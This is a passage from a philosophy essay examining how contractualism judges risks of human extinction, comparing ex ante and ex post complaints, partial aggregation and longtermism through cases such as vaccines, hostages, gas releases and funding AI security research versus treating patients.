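2. She reasonably judges that it will enable somebody else to achieve a greater good.
3. If the beneficiary fails to promote that good, he wrongs her.

Their main example is a liver transplant. Jeff is dying through no fault of his own, and a stranger, Michael, gives him part of his liver, which takes ten years off Michael's life. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. His drinking seems not just foolish but a wrong to Michael. Similarly, people in the past gave up their lives or livelihoods for posterity. If humanity chooses to die out, their sacrifices achieve less than they could have, so the choice wrongs them even if everyone alive agrees to it.

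This suits Scanlon's theory better than an appeal to the value of civilisation would, because he thinks we owe justification to past people too. If people can care about what happens after their deaths, as Scheffler argues, then others can presumably let them down after their deaths, even though the dead will never find out.

Finneron-Burns replied in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021) that the meaning of "realising the benefits of a sacrifice" is ambiguous, and that the argument assumes without support that existing can benefit people. She also denied that the living betray anybody's trust. According to Kaczmarek and Beard, she holds that trust requires a prior agreement, and we never agreed to anything with our ancestors. If she gives her neighbours a million dollars in the hope that they will pay for their children's education, and they spend it on a new kitchen, they haven't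 betrayed her trust.

Kaczmarek and Beard answer that they have, but with adequate justification. The donor trusted her neighbours to respond to the moral reasons her gift created, and this kind of trust doesn't need an agreement. But paying for college would mean going without the kitchen, which may be more than she can ask. They also argue that a sacrifice can be more or less worthwhile, and that how far the beneficiary has to go depends partly on how much he would have to give up.

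They claim only that existing would benefit future people, which makes the sacrifices of the dead more worthwhile, and they point out that they never attribute a complaint to the unborn. For example, many people now alive would never have been born if the Cold War had ended in a nuclear exchange, and they can be grateful to Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, who helped to prevent one by disobeying military orders during false alarms. This is a fair reply to a contractualist, who can agree that existing is good for people while denying that those who never exist can object.

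The harder problem is how much the dead can demand. If a soldier died in 1944 so that his daughter could grow up in freedom, and she did, he achieved what he meant to. Extinction three centuries later doesn't obviously waste his death. Kaczmarek and Beard could say that his sacrifice would have been more worthwhile if humanity had lasted, but by that reasoning the living would also wrong him a little whenever they wasted an evening of their freedom. Kaczmarek and Beard could accept this and say that such wrongs are usually easy to justify.

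Honouring the claims of the dead might also mean overriding living people's control over their own bodies, which Kaczmarek and Beard's restrictions largely rule out. They say that nobody can oblige another person to sacrifice more than she did herself, and that duties to the past should broadly fit the long-term interests of the living and their idea of a good life. Pregnancy and twenty years of parenthood don't fit the life of someone who never wanted a child. If each couple is justified in disappointing the dead, it is hard to see why all of them together would not be, unless some would give up very little by having children.

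The claims of the dead matter more when honouring them is easy. The last woman alive could start a machine that would raise a new generation, but she would rather spend the afternoon gardening. If Kaczmarek and Beard are right, she may wrong the people who built the machine by leaving it off, assuming they gave up their own comfort so that humanity could have another chance, even though she had seemed to wrong no one.

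### How much worse than other mass killings

On Finneron-Burns's account, causing extinction is wrong in much the same way as any mass killing. Suppose the gas kills everyone on Earth, but a thousand people living on Mars survive and eventually repopulate the Earth. If no one lived on Mars, each person on Earth would lose just as much of her own life. More of the victims' projects would come to nothing, and perhaps the sacrifices of people who died earlier would too, but these complaints add little to each victim's complaint about being killed.

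The same comparison determines what people must give up to prevent extinction. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns considers whether avoiding extinction from climate change might require deep cuts in meat, travel and conveniences such as washing machines. She isn't sure whether any value in humanity could outweigh actual people's suffering for the sake of the species. Under her contractualist account, the case for the cuts has to come from the people whom climate change would starve or drive from their homes, and from anyone else with a complaint of their own. The loss of the species itself doesn't strengthen that case.

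Each of the dead can object to the waste of what she gave up. If she gave up ten years, her objection should reflect the loss of those ten years, not the happiness of a trillion strangers. The dead might seem to be an exception because Kaczmarek and Beard hold that a sacrifice can always become more worthwhile, so a billion more years of good lives would give Michael's counterparts in the past an enormous complaint. But a complaint that grew in this way would bring back the excluded sum, just as Parfit's revision of Scanlon's theory would.

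Scheffler's conjecture doesn't make the length of the lost future important either. He points out that hardly anyone is troubled to learn that the universe will end in billions of years. He thinks we need humanity to survive for a "healthy and indefinitely long period after our own deaths". A cancer researcher would be devastated to learn that everyone will die in 2100. If she learned that everyone would die in ten thousand years, she would probably go back to her laboratory, although nearly all of Parfit's billion years would still be lost. The people living when that end came could object as strongly as we could if it came tomorrow. Their objections would be the same whether the Earth had a billion habitable years left or only a thousand.

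## Objecting to a risk when no victim can be named

When governments and companies risk a catastrophe, they are almost always accepting a small chance of one, and at that point nobody can say who will die, or whether anyone will. This is a problem for contractualists even when the risk falls short of extinction, because it isn't clear how strongly someone can object to a danger that will probably never harm her.

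The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Bob, who benefits from cars all his life until a careful driver accidentally kills him while he walks his dog. As things turned out, Bob would have been better off if nobody had driven, and his early death is a much heavier burden than the inconvenience of living without cars. In a large city, somebody is almost certain to end up in Bob's position. If that person's full loss counts, contractualists have to forbid driving.

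The same reasoning would forbid air travel and most construction work. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, cites Elizabeth Ashford's warning that it would be extremely burdensome to avoid everything that carries even a remote risk to people who gain nothing from it. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, concludes that many of the principles contractualists propose amount to aggregation, and that the rest would rule out all action if we applied them to ordinary risky conduct.

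If contractualists confined their theory to harms that are certain, it would hardly ever apply. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, quotes Fried's point that even someone who fires a gun at another person may have forgotten to load it. The alternative is to count only how a choice affects each person's prospects. Bob, for example, had good reason to accept the risk of being killed by a car, because his chance of dying that way was tiny and the benefits of driving were large. But this measure can permit grave harm to a few people for the sake of small gains to many, which contractualists hoped to avoid by refusing to add complaints together.

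### One choice measured in two ways

An ex ante complaint depends on how a choice changes a person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. An ex post complaint depends on the harm the eventual victim would suffer, and it usually counts for less the less likely it is that there will be a victim. A contractualist who uses the ex post measure still has to judge the choice in advance, so she anticipates the complaint of a person she can't yet identify.

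Scanlon favoured the ex post measure in 1998 but later changed his mind, crediting an early version of an article by Johann Frick. Frick (2015) defends the ex ante measure in *Contractualism and social risk*. Rüger sets out Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless we give them one of three vaccines. Rüger assigns a value of 10 to full health, 8 to life with one paralysed leg and 0 to death.

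| | What happens | A child's expected level | Lowest final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine 1 | Every child lives, but with one leg paralysed | 8 | 8 |
| Vaccine 2 | Each child has a 99.9 per cent chance of full health and a 0.1 per cent chance of death | 9.99 | 0, almost certainly |
| Vaccine 3 | 999,000 children stay healthy, and 1,000 whose names we know die | 10 or 0 | 0 |

Suppose we must choose between the first two vaccines. Ex ante, Vaccine 2 gives each child an expected level of 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0 = 9.99, compared with 8 under Vaccine 1. Every child has an ex ante complaint against Vaccine 1 and none against Vaccine 2, so we should choose Vaccine 2.

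Ex post, we have to consider the children who will die. If the risks are independent, we can expect about 1,000 deaths, and the chance that nobody dies is 0.999 to the power of a million, which is too small to matter. A child who dies would have lived at level 8 with Vaccine 1, so she loses 8. A child who gets Vaccine 1 loses at most 2. We should therefore choose Vaccine 1, which paralyses a leg of every child but saves about a thousand lives.

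Vaccine 1 is better than Vaccine 3 on both measures, since a doomed child would lose 8 and the others would gain only 2. The measures again give different results for Vaccines 2 and 3. Ex post, the two are nearly equal, because about a thousand children die either way. Ex ante, Vaccine 3 is far worse, because a thousand particular children have no chance of survival. Frick thinks the ex post measure leaves out the difference between knowing that someone will die and knowing that a particular person will die.

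### The case for judging by prospects

Frick's main argument starts with one child, Ann. If she were the only patient and we cared only about her, we would give her Vaccine 2. We would do the same for a second child in the same position, if treating him made no difference to Ann. We could go on adding children until there were a million, and Vaccine 2 would be in the interest of each of them. Afterwards we could tell every family that we had done what was best for their child, as far as anyone knew, which we couldn't say if we had chosen Vaccine 1.

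The argument supports ex ante Pareto, the principle that we should choose an option if it gives every person higher expected well-being than any other option does. Anyone who rejects the principle has to explain how a treatment that is right for Ann becomes wrong when enough other children need it too.

The best answer Steuwer (2021) finds, in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, appeals to a guardian who looks after all the children and knows everything about them. If their genes already settle which children the vaccine will fail to protect, she would know that those children will die if they are given it. Those children would accept the vaccine only because they lacked this information, and consent that depends on ignorance carries little weight. Steuwer thinks this answer succeeds when it is already settled who will die, but not when it is still open, because then even a guardian who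 knew all the facts would accept the gamble for each child.

Judging a policy by each person's prospects seems to allow a hospital to pick a few people at random and perform painful experiments on them, provided the medical benefits are large enough to improve everyone's prospects before the draw. Frick avoids this with his decomposition test, which requires each separate action in a policy to be justifiable to each person. The experiments fail this test because, after the draw, the hospital knows whom it is about to hurt and cannot justify the experiments to them.

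Steuwer applies the test to a story that Anatol Rapoport told but couldn't vouch for, about an Allied air base in the Second World War. The pilots had a one in four chance of surviving their missions. Under an alternative plan, half of them would have flown with more bombs and too little fuel to return, and the rest would not have flown. Choosing who flew by lot would have doubled each pilot's chance of survival, but the commanders would have had to send particular men to certain death.

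Frick also admits that comparing individuals' prospects doesn't settle every case. Suppose we can either rescue Jones, who is trapped in a mine, or spend the money on making the mine safer for 100 future workers, reducing each one's risk of death from 3 to 1 per cent. We would expect the safety work to save two lives, but Frick would rescue Jones, because no worker's claim to a reduction of two percentage points is as strong as Jones's claim to escape certain death. With 1,000 workers, we would expect it to save 20 lives. Frick concedes that with enough workers we should let Jones die, and that contractualists must then appeal to principles about people's well-being in general. Rüger finds this ad hoc, and points out that defenders of the ex post measure could make the same appeal when their own theory gives an implausible answer.

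### When ignorance hides the victim

Rüger's main objection to Frick uses a case in which a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one made of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. You must let him fire either at the ordinary box, which will kill the person inside, or at the 25 others, where debris will slightly but permanently disfigure the occupants, leaving them at 9.5 out of 10. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, any contractualist will say you should save her.

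Suppose the boxes are opaque, so that anybody might be in the ordinary one. If the villain fires at that box, each hostage's expected level is 25/26 × 10, or about 9.62. If he fires at the others, it is 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5, or about 9.52. Ex ante, every hostage does better if you let him kill whoever is in the ordinary box.

The result of the calculation depends on the number of slight injuries. If only 19 hostages were in heavy glass, it would favour saving the one in the ordinary box, and with 20 it would be a tie. Rüger thinks this is the kind of aggregation contractualists set out to avoid, since the twenty-first disfigurement doesn't make any of the others worse. Frick calls it "counting the numbers without aggregating". He can point out that extra hostages improve each person's own odds of being in heavy glass, so each has her own reason to care about the number.

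Each person's odds are good only because nobody can see into the boxes. Frick allows us to act on such ignorance when finding out who the victims are would take a great deal of resources. But someone who could easily find out and refused to look could hardly appeal to the victim's good prospects.

Steuwer reports a case from Michael Otsuka in which the government can stop a deadly pathogen only by releasing one of two hazards. One will cost Bob Johnson of Florida a leg. The other will drift over California and kill exactly one of its 40 million residents, who has a rare genetic predisposition. Each Californian's risk is a trivial one in 40 million, but Otsuka argues that the victim has a stronger complaint than Bob because a real person will suffer the full harm of death, and only our ignorance prevents us from naming her.

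He reaches the same verdict when chance picks the victim. In Wheel, a giant roulette wheel drops a ball on one Californian. In Guns, a separate randomised gun points at each Californian, with a one in 40 million chance of firing. The chance that at least one person dies is then 63 per cent, so an ex post contractualist can discount the worst-off Californian's complaint by 37 per cent, whoever that person turns out to be, but the complaint is still very strong.

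Steuwer agrees about the genetic case but not about Wheel. Before releasing the hazard, a president could address an apology to "the Californian with the genetic predisposition", and she would already owe it to one particular person. In Wheel, nobody is yet "the Californian whom the ball will hit". Steuwer therefore gives full weight to doomed victims, whose fate is settled before we act, and counts only the small risk to victims who are merely unlucky. He calls this objective ex ante contractualism because it depends on the real chances people face, not on what we know about them.

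This explains why making the boxes opaque shouldn't matter, since somebody is already in the ordinary one. It also means that a vaccine's permissibility can depend on whether it kills through an inherited gene or a random mutation. Steuwer accepts this. He also accepts that we should save Bob Johnson's leg even if the wheel dropped ten balls, though he allows that some number of deaths would override the theory.

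### People who have not been conceived

So far everyone at risk has been alive, so we could at least ask how a choice affected each person's chances. This is much harder to ask about someone who will be born in 2200, because there is nobody now who has that person's prospects. We could speak of the tiny chance that a particular egg and sperm will meet, but no company burying waste could work out how its decision affects that chance. The ex ante contractualist has to pick out the future person by a description instead, such as "the first person born in 2200".

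The choice of description can change the verdict even for living people. Steuwer adapts a case from Anna Mahtani, who credits Caspar Hare with the idea. Deborah and Eric are unconscious. One has disease x and the other has disease y, but the doctor doesn't know who has which, and she must give both the same treatment. If she thinks of them by name, their prospects are identical and there seems to be no conflict between them. But she can see that helping one may harm the other if she thinks of them as "the patient with disease x" and "the patient with disease y".

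Adding a third patient, Fiona, changes the verdict. Suppose two of the three have disease x and the other has disease y. With Drug A, the two with disease x would be cured and the one with disease y would die, while Drug B would help all three moderately.

| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Deborah, Eric or Fiona, by name | 6.67 | 6 |
| A patient with disease x | 10 | 6 |
| The patient with disease y | 0 | 6 |

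Every patient has better prospects with Drug A if the doctor identifies them by name. But if she identifies them by disease, one patient would lose 6 with Drug A, while nobody would lose more than 4 with Drug B, so a contractualist should choose Drug B. Steuwer thinks the doctor should identify her patients by disease, because she knows that their interests conflict and shouldn't pretend otherwise.

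In the doctor's case, one of the three already has disease y, but there is no such fact about the people of 2200. Suppose a company wants to bury a chemical that will reach the groundwater in that year and kill everyone with a certain gene, which about one person in a thousand carries. The first person born in 2200 has a 0.1 per cent chance of dying from it, while the first *carrier* born that year is certain to die. The company can use either description today, but neither yet identifies a particular person.

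If an ex ante contractualist could use any description that somebody will eventually satisfy, she could use "the first person the chemical kills", and would then be using the ex post measure. Curran (2025) draws a stricter line in *Longtermism and aggregation*. On her definition, we judge a choice ex ante when the way we pick people out selects the same individuals whatever happens, and ex post when the individuals selected depend on the outcome. "The first person born in 2200" fails the ex ante test, because who it fits depends on what happens before then. Every other description of someone not yet conceived also fails, unless it identifies an egg and a sperm that already exist.

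A strict ex ante contractualist therefore can't consider the people of 2200. If she relaxes the rule and considers their position, as defenders of the types-of-persons approach do, she must say which descriptions of that position are acceptable. The most promising answer is to exclude only descriptions that mention how the risk turns out. This excludes "the first victim" but allows "the carrier of the gene", whose complaint would then have its full weight. This answer fits the spirit of Steuwer's view but not his definitions, which cover only descriptions based on what has already happened.

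Extinction adds a problem, because a description such as "the first person born in 2200" may fit nobody. Suppose a risky policy has a 20 per cent chance of ending humanity in 2150, and otherwise gives people born in 2200 a well-being level of 90. A safe policy gives them 80 for certain. If we consider only outcomes in which the first person born in 2200 exists, she can expect 90 under the risky policy and 80 under the safe one, so she has no complaint against the risk. If we count never being born as 0, her expected level under the risky policy falls to 0.8 × 90 = 72, and she ought to object. But this treats non-existence as a loss, which a contractualist who excludes merely possible people can't do. The objection has to come from someone like the first person born in 2130, who would be about 20 when humanity ended.

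### When everyone is a victim or no one is

Deaths are correlated when one person's chance of dying depends on whether others die too. In an extinction the correlation is perfect, because the catastrophe either kills everyone or doesn't happen.

Steuwer adds a case called Gas to Otsuka's series. In this case, a gas released over California will almost certainly be harmless, but it has a one in 40 million chance of becoming toxic and killing the whole population.

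| | Each Californian's risk | Expected deaths | Chance that anyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 1 in 40 million | 1 | 100 per cent |
| Guns | 1 in 40 million | 1 | 63 per cent |
| Gas | 1 in 40 million | 1 | 1 in 40 million |

The three cases are the same when measured ex ante but differ enormously when measured ex post. In Wheel there will certainly be a victim, so her complaint has its full weight, whereas in Gas we have to discount the worst-off person's complaint almost to nothing. The ex post measure therefore gives people who can't be named no more protection than the ex ante measure does when everyone shares the same fate, although it had seemed to protect them.

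Steuwer uses this to attack ex post contractualism. Its defenders want to discount complaints by their improbability and also to treat choices alike when the expected number of deaths is the same. Gas shows that they can't do both. They could multiply the discounted complaint by the 40 million people who share it. But then they would have no good reason to refuse to weigh the combined complaints of millions of football fans against the complaint of a man suffering electric shocks in a television station, which is Scanlon's own example of what we must not do.

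Zameska (2025) argues in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* that contractualists should stop treating such cases alike. A standpoint is definite if we know that an actual person will occupy it, and indefinite otherwise. Zameska gives priority to definite standpoints because only actual people can supply the reasons contractualists care about. The victim's standpoint is definite in Wheel but indefinite in Gas.

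The same goes for extinction. Suppose a project exposes each of eight billion people to a one in 10,000 risk of death. If the risks are independent, about 800,000 people will die, and an ex post contractualist will forbid the project unless the alternative is comparably terrible for someone. If there is instead a single one in 10,000 chance that everyone dies, the expected number of deaths is still 800,000, but the strongest complaint anyone has is against a one in 10,000 chance of death. Curran's example of an AI catastrophe that threatens a whole country also has this structure.

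Distinguishing doomed victims from unlucky ones doesn't help much either. An asteroid may already be on course to destroy the Earth, but astronomers can only put the chance at 1 per cent. If it is, we are all doomed. But we can't tell from any description of a person, however detailed, whether she is a victim, because the uncertainty is about the asteroid, so we can only go by the 1 per cent chance.

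A 1 per cent risk of death is a serious danger to each person, whether or not we add up the deaths. A contractualist can therefore condemn a large risk of extinction on the same grounds as a large risk to a single life. The correlation between people's risks is a problem for her view only when each person's risk is very small.

### Paying for the risk

We often make risks acceptable by promising to compensate the people they injure. Rahul Kumar defends air travel this way. In his example, Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies, lives under a flight path where falling debris might hit him. Kumar thinks a principle permitting flights can be justified to Jeb if it requires airlines to take due care and gives anyone they injure a claim to compensation.

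Endörfer asks which measure of complaints supports such a claim. In his version, ten million people live under flight paths, and each has a one in a million chance of losing an arm. The airlines can either pay each person they injure 500,000 dollars, which is full compensation, or give everyone 50 cents in advance. Both schemes are worth 50 cents to each person ex ante, so if only prospects matter, Jeb, one of the residents, has no reason to prefer the first. By the same measure, he should prefer a dollar in advance to full compensation for injury. If he then lost his arm, the airlines could answer his complaint by pointing out that he had already received the dollar.

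Endörfer calls this callous, and argues that the ex post measure does better. It requires compensating the people who actually get hurt, and once they are fully compensated, their complaint no longer rules out flying. So the ex post measure forbids less than its critics suppose. But nobody can compensate a person for her own death, so for fatal risks Endörfer compares deaths with deaths. We may let ambulances speed if they save more people than they kill. Where only lesser benefits are at stake and someone is almost certain to die, he thinks we should give up the activity.

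If debris killed Jeb, his family could still receive money, a court could punish a careless airline, and engineers could learn from the accident. After an extinction there would be no family, court or airline, so any payment would have to be made in advance. If each of eight billion people would accept a one-in-a-million risk of death for ten dollars, a project that carried such a risk would have to pay 80 billion dollars before it began. Those payments wouldn't be callous in the way that Jeb's dollar is, because nobody would be refusing to help a survivor. But due care would be the only one of Kumar's two conditions left, and people would have to take all of that care beforehand.

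Paying people in advance might still not justify putting them at risk. Endörfer points out that it would be wrong to fire a partly loaded revolver at strangers' legs even if you compensated them fully, because people can object to how you treat them as well as to the injury. Someone who received ten dollars but had no say in the project might object in the same way.

### One person's risks under a general principle

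Scanlon's test applies to principles rather than single acts, so a permission for one laboratory covers every laboratory in the same position. We therefore have to ask what a person's life would be like if all those laboratories used the permission.

Suppose a laboratory wants to run an experiment with a one in 10,000 chance of releasing a virus that would kill everybody. If laboratories run 200 such experiments during someone's life, and the risks are independent, her chance of dying from one of them is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰, or about 2 per cent. This sum combines only risks to her, so it doesn't break the individualist restriction. The same calculation applies when many AI developers rely on the same permission.

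Her benefits also add up. Each of the 200 experiments might lead to a new medicine, and a ban would deny her all of those chances. The Stanford entry uses similar reasoning to answer Jeb. He gains nothing from flying, but under a broader principle that covers risky activities in general, he gains a great deal from living in a society where people may pursue their own way of life. Adding up dangers and benefits therefore counts against a permission only when the dangers grow faster than the benefits, for instance because most of the laboratories repeat one another's work.

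One of Steuwer's objections to the ex post measure also fails if we consider the effects of a principle's general acceptance. In his example, a pollutant will make every Californian lose a little finger unless the authorities release a chemical that carries an independent one in 40 million risk of death for each person. If the state decides, the chance that somebody dies is 63 per cent, and the risk may be unacceptable. If Santa Barbara County decides for its 450,000 residents, the chance is only about 1 per cent, and the risk may be acceptable. Every county could then be permitted to release the chemical even though the state was not. But a principle that permits one county to release it permits them all, so the chance that somebody dies under that principle is 63 per cent whoever decides.

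This answer again exposes the ex post contractualist to Ashford's worry about forbidding nearly everything, because if enough people act on a principle for long enough, it will almost certainly kill somebody, even if each act is very safe. The ex ante contractualist avoids this worry because she counts only the risks that one person faces, but she therefore adds up risks over only a single lifetime. If laboratories carried on at the same rate for a thousand years, there would be about a 22 per cent chance that one of their experiments had wiped out humanity, although nobody would have faced a lifetime risk of much more than 2 per cent.

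## Small chances for many people against large benefits for a few

Under the individualist restriction, a contractualist can add up the risks that one person runs but can't add one person's risks or burdens to another's. Scanlon supports the restriction with his Transmitter Room example. In the version given in Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF*, an analysis of where charitable money should go, a technician named Jones is stuck to exposed wires during the worldwide broadcast of the World Cup final and is getting very painful shocks. You can end the shocks by switching off the equipment, but the viewers would then miss ten minutes of the match.

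Most people think you should switch it off, however many viewers there are. If we added up the viewers' disappointment, a large enough audience would outweigh Jones. A contractualist instead uses pairwise comparison, weighing his complaint against one viewer's at a time. Each viewer loses ten minutes of football, which is trivial beside what Jones suffers, and her loss is no greater when millions of others miss the match too. Curran gives the usual reason for refusing to add, which is that nobody experiences the sum of the disappointments, so nobody has a complaint that large.

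The restriction seems to give the wrong answer when everyone stands to lose the same thing. If you can rescue either one stranger or two others from drowning, pairwise comparison produces a tie. Scanlon argues that you should still rescue the two. If you saved the lone stranger or tossed a coin, one of the pair could object that you were treating the case as though she weren't there. The objection is hers alone, so it doesn't require adding claims together. Critics suspect that the argument combines the pair's claims after all, because the second person can break the tie only if the first has already created it.

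Rethink Priorities tries to extend the argument to unequal harms. Suppose you can either save Nora from death or save some other people from permanent paraplegia, but not both. If there is only one other person, you should save Nora. A second person could complain if you acted as though she made no difference, so perhaps you should hold a lottery weighted in Nora's favour. As the group grows, you would eventually have to save the group. This seems weaker than Scanlon's argument, because there was never a tie for the second person to break. Someone who saves Nora has taken the second person into account, because she has compared that person's claim with Nora's and found it weaker, just as she did with the first person's.

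### When smaller complaints can add up

Still, many people would let one person die to save ten from quadriplegia, though they wouldn't do it to spare any number of people a headache. Partial aggregation fits both judgements. It lets us add up only relevant complaints, meaning those that are strong enough compared with the strongest complaint on the other side. We ignore weaker complaints, however many there are. A contractualist who accepts this gives up part of the individualist restriction, though she still decides which complaints are relevant by comparing one person's with another's.

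The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve explains relevance by asking what each person may refuse to give up for someone else. We may care more about our own lives than about strangers', but only up to a point. You may refuse to save a stranger's life if doing so would leave you quadriplegic, so quadriplegia is relevant to death. But a headache isn't relevant to death, because you may not let a stranger die to avoid one, and so someone with a headache has no right to insist on relief while another person is dying. Curran bases her Sacrifice Test on this idea. Under the test, one harm is relevant to another only if a person may refuse to suffer the first to spare someone else the second.

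### Ten patients and a hundred million citizens

Curran applies these ideas to longtermism, the view that improving the prospects of people in the very far future is a main moral priority of our time. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill, who defend this view, think we should expect at least 100 trillion future people, even on very conservative assumptions. If so, an action that very slightly improves each of their prospects could do more expected good than anything we can do for people alive today.

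In her main example, a philanthropist called Arthur can pay to treat ten patients who will certainly die without his help. He can instead fund research on AI security, which would halve the risk that an AI catastrophe kills everyone in a country of 100 million people.

| | Each patient | Each citizen |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death without Arthur's money | Certain | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Risk of death with it | Close to zero | 5 in 10,000,000 |
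| Number of people | 10 | 100,000,000 |
| Lives saved in expectation | About 10 | 50 |

The research saves 40 more lives in expectation. But it raises each citizen's chance of survival by only five in ten million, so a patient would gain about two million times as much as a citizen.

Curran assesses the choice by four theories, which differ in whether they measure complaints ex ante or ex post and whether they allow partial aggregation. On the simplest, the ex ante theory without aggregation, Arthur must treat the patients, because each patient's complaint is far stronger than any citizen's and the citizens' complaints may not be combined.

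Under partial aggregation, the citizens' complaints count only if they are relevant to a patient's. Curran imagines that Harry sees a child choking on a sweet across the road. Nobody else can help, but visibility is poor, and Harry runs a very small risk of being killed by a car if he crosses. Most people think he has to cross. A tiny risk of death therefore fails the Sacrifice Test against near-certain death, and Arthur should disregard the citizens' complaints as he would headaches.

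The ex post measure would be more favourable to the citizens if their risks were independent. About a hundred citizens would then die without the research and fifty with it, so Arthur could tell the patients that he had let ten people die to save fifty. But the risk is shared, as in Steuwer's Gas case, so there is no possible outcome in which the research saves fifty people. The citizens instead have 100 million complaints of death, each discounted by 99.99995 per cent. Compared one at a time, each is weaker than a patient's complaint. The citizens' complaints also seem to fail the Sacrifice Test, since I couldn't let someone die to avoid a five-in-ten-million chance of dying myself.

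| | If the citizens' risks were independent | With the shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante, no aggregation | Treat the patients | Treat the patients |
| Ex ante, partial aggregation | Treat the patients | Treat the patients |
| Ex post, no aggregation | Fund the research, if numbers can break ties | Treat the patients |
| Ex post, partial aggregation | Fund the research | Treat the patients |

Curran defends treating the two columns differently, even though the expected number of deaths is the same, because she thinks an expected number matters only as a guide to what we should expect to happen. If Arthur treats the patients, he can be almost certain that no citizen will die as a result. He therefore can't justify abandoning the patients by pointing to anyone he expects to save, and Curran thinks it would be disrespectful to let the citizens' weak complaints count against those of the patients.

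Harry's case supports this less firmly than it seems to. Suppose that saving the child required 100 million people to cross dangerous roads, each with an independent five-in-ten-million chance of being killed. Any one of them, considered alone, should be willing to cross. But about fifty of them would die to save one child, and it is hard to believe we should ask this of them. If crossing gave each of them a headache instead, supporters of partial aggregation would say they should all cross. So tiny risks of death may differ from headaches in a way that the Sacrifice Test does not capture.

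### Discounting before or after

Curran discounts each complaint for its improbability and then asks whether what remains is relevant. She credits Kacper Kowalczyk with pointing out that we could test for relevance first and discount afterwards. Both groups face death, so the citizens' complaints would all count as relevant. After discounting, they would add up to 100,000,000 × 0.0000005 = 50 deaths, which outweighs the patients' ten.

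She replies that this order would forbid almost everything. Suppose a new flight path would shorten many journeys but expose the only inhabitant of a remote island to a tiny risk that a plane will fall on him. A shorter journey is too small a benefit to be relevant when the competing harm is death. If we settle relevance before we discount each complaint by its probability, the islander's complaint excludes the passengers' complaints, and he can veto the route however small the danger.

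Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, proposes a view that would help the citizens without giving the islander a veto. He thinks we have been using "strength" for both a complaint's power to stay relevant when it competes with a stronger one and its power to make weaker complaints irrelevant. On his view, the first depends on how bad the harm would be if it happened, while the second depends on the harm discounted by its improbability. The citizens' complaints stay relevant because they concern death. The islander's complaint also concerns death, but that death is too improbable for the complaint to exclude those of the passengers, which can therefore add up against it.

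Francis argues for this by imagining a lottery that will kill 800 of eight million New Yorkers, chosen at random, unless we let a Californian named Ted die. He thinks we should clearly save the 800. For partial aggregation to allow that, each New Yorker's one-in-10,000 risk must be relevant to Ted's certain death. But relevance is supposed to depend on comparing one individual with another, so whether one New Yorker's complaint is relevant can't depend on whether the others would die in the same event. Her complaint must still be relevant if there is instead a one-in-10,000 chance that all eight million die together. Francis concludes that we should remove that shared risk even if it means letting a hundred Texans die. By the same reasoning, Arthur should fund the research.

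Defenders of the ex post measure could deny that complaints work like this, because they assign the complaint to whoever turns out to be the victim. Francis replies with another lottery. Suppose 99 million people each hold one of a hundred million tickets, and the holder of the winning ticket will die. We can either stop the draw or prevent 99 million other people from each breaking a finger. Somebody will almost certainly die, so on the ex post view the broken fingers are irrelevant. If Bill were the only person with a ticket, the broken fingers would count and we could prevent them. Yet Bill's danger is the same in both cases, so the ex post view makes the relevance of a broken finger depend on how many other people are at risk.

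Strict contractualists can't adopt Francis's proposal, because it still adds complaints together once they count as relevant. Francis admits that it also has an awkward result. Suppose we can prevent either the death of one Californian picked at random or a migraine for everyone in Texas, but not both. Each Californian's risk is too small to exclude the migraines, so the proposal implies that if there are enough migraines, we should prevent them and let the Californian die.

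The philosopher Joe Horton thinks a theory of partial aggregation is inadequate if it puts a known person's life ahead of any number of trivial harms but puts the trivial harms ahead of an unknown person's life. He says that would be bizarre. Francis replies with the example of seat-back screens on aeroplanes. Making them pollutes the air, and if pollution is proportional to spending, that pollution may kill between 100 and 330 people a year. Few people think it obvious that we should stop making the screens, but many more would if the factories were certain to poison several people we could name.

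Horton favours aggregating in every case. That would let Arthur fund the research but would also leave Jones on the wires if the audience were large enough. Curran accepts that her conclusion might count against theories that restrict aggregation rather than against longtermism. She thinks a plausible theory should at least permit us to work on catastrophic risks and should forbid sacrificing one person to spare many an inconvenience. She suspects no theory can consistently do both.

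### What longtermism needs from aggregation

In *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, Moreno traces the case for longtermism to the assumption that we can aggregate the moral importance of individuals. On this account, future people come first because there will be so many more of them. Moreno explores what follows from rejecting aggregation entirely, rather than accepting it in some cases.

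Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, looks for the exact point where the argument breaks down. Greaves and MacAskill try to move from a claim about value to a claim about duty, roughly as follows:

1. In many decisions, the option that is best for the far future is also the best option overall, and by an enormous margin.
2. When the difference in value is that large, ordinary moral restrictions and permissions give way.
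3. So in those decisions we ought to do what is best for the far future.

The second premise, the Stakes Principle, seems plausible because of examples such as lying to a murderer to save ten people. But each of those ten has more to lose than the murderer has. Heikkinen compares this with letting one person die so that nobody in the history of the universe ever has a broken nail. The total stakes could be just as large, but only the person who dies has much at stake. Someone who rejects unrestricted aggregation can therefore accept the principle in the first case and deny it in the second.

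Two more of Heikkinen's examples show how the case for longtermist projects can depend on adding up benefits across many people. Lisa has a million dollars to spend on medical care. She can save one person's life or set up a foundation that will treat minor ailments for centuries and help at least a million people. Sarah can give a million dollars to GiveDirectly, a charity that would give cash to about a thousand very poor households, or to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose work on AI has a very small chance of greatly helping an enormous number of future people. In both cases, no future person has a claim as strong as those of the people who need help now, because Lisa's foundation would reliably give each patient only a small benefit and the large benefits from the institute's work are improbable.

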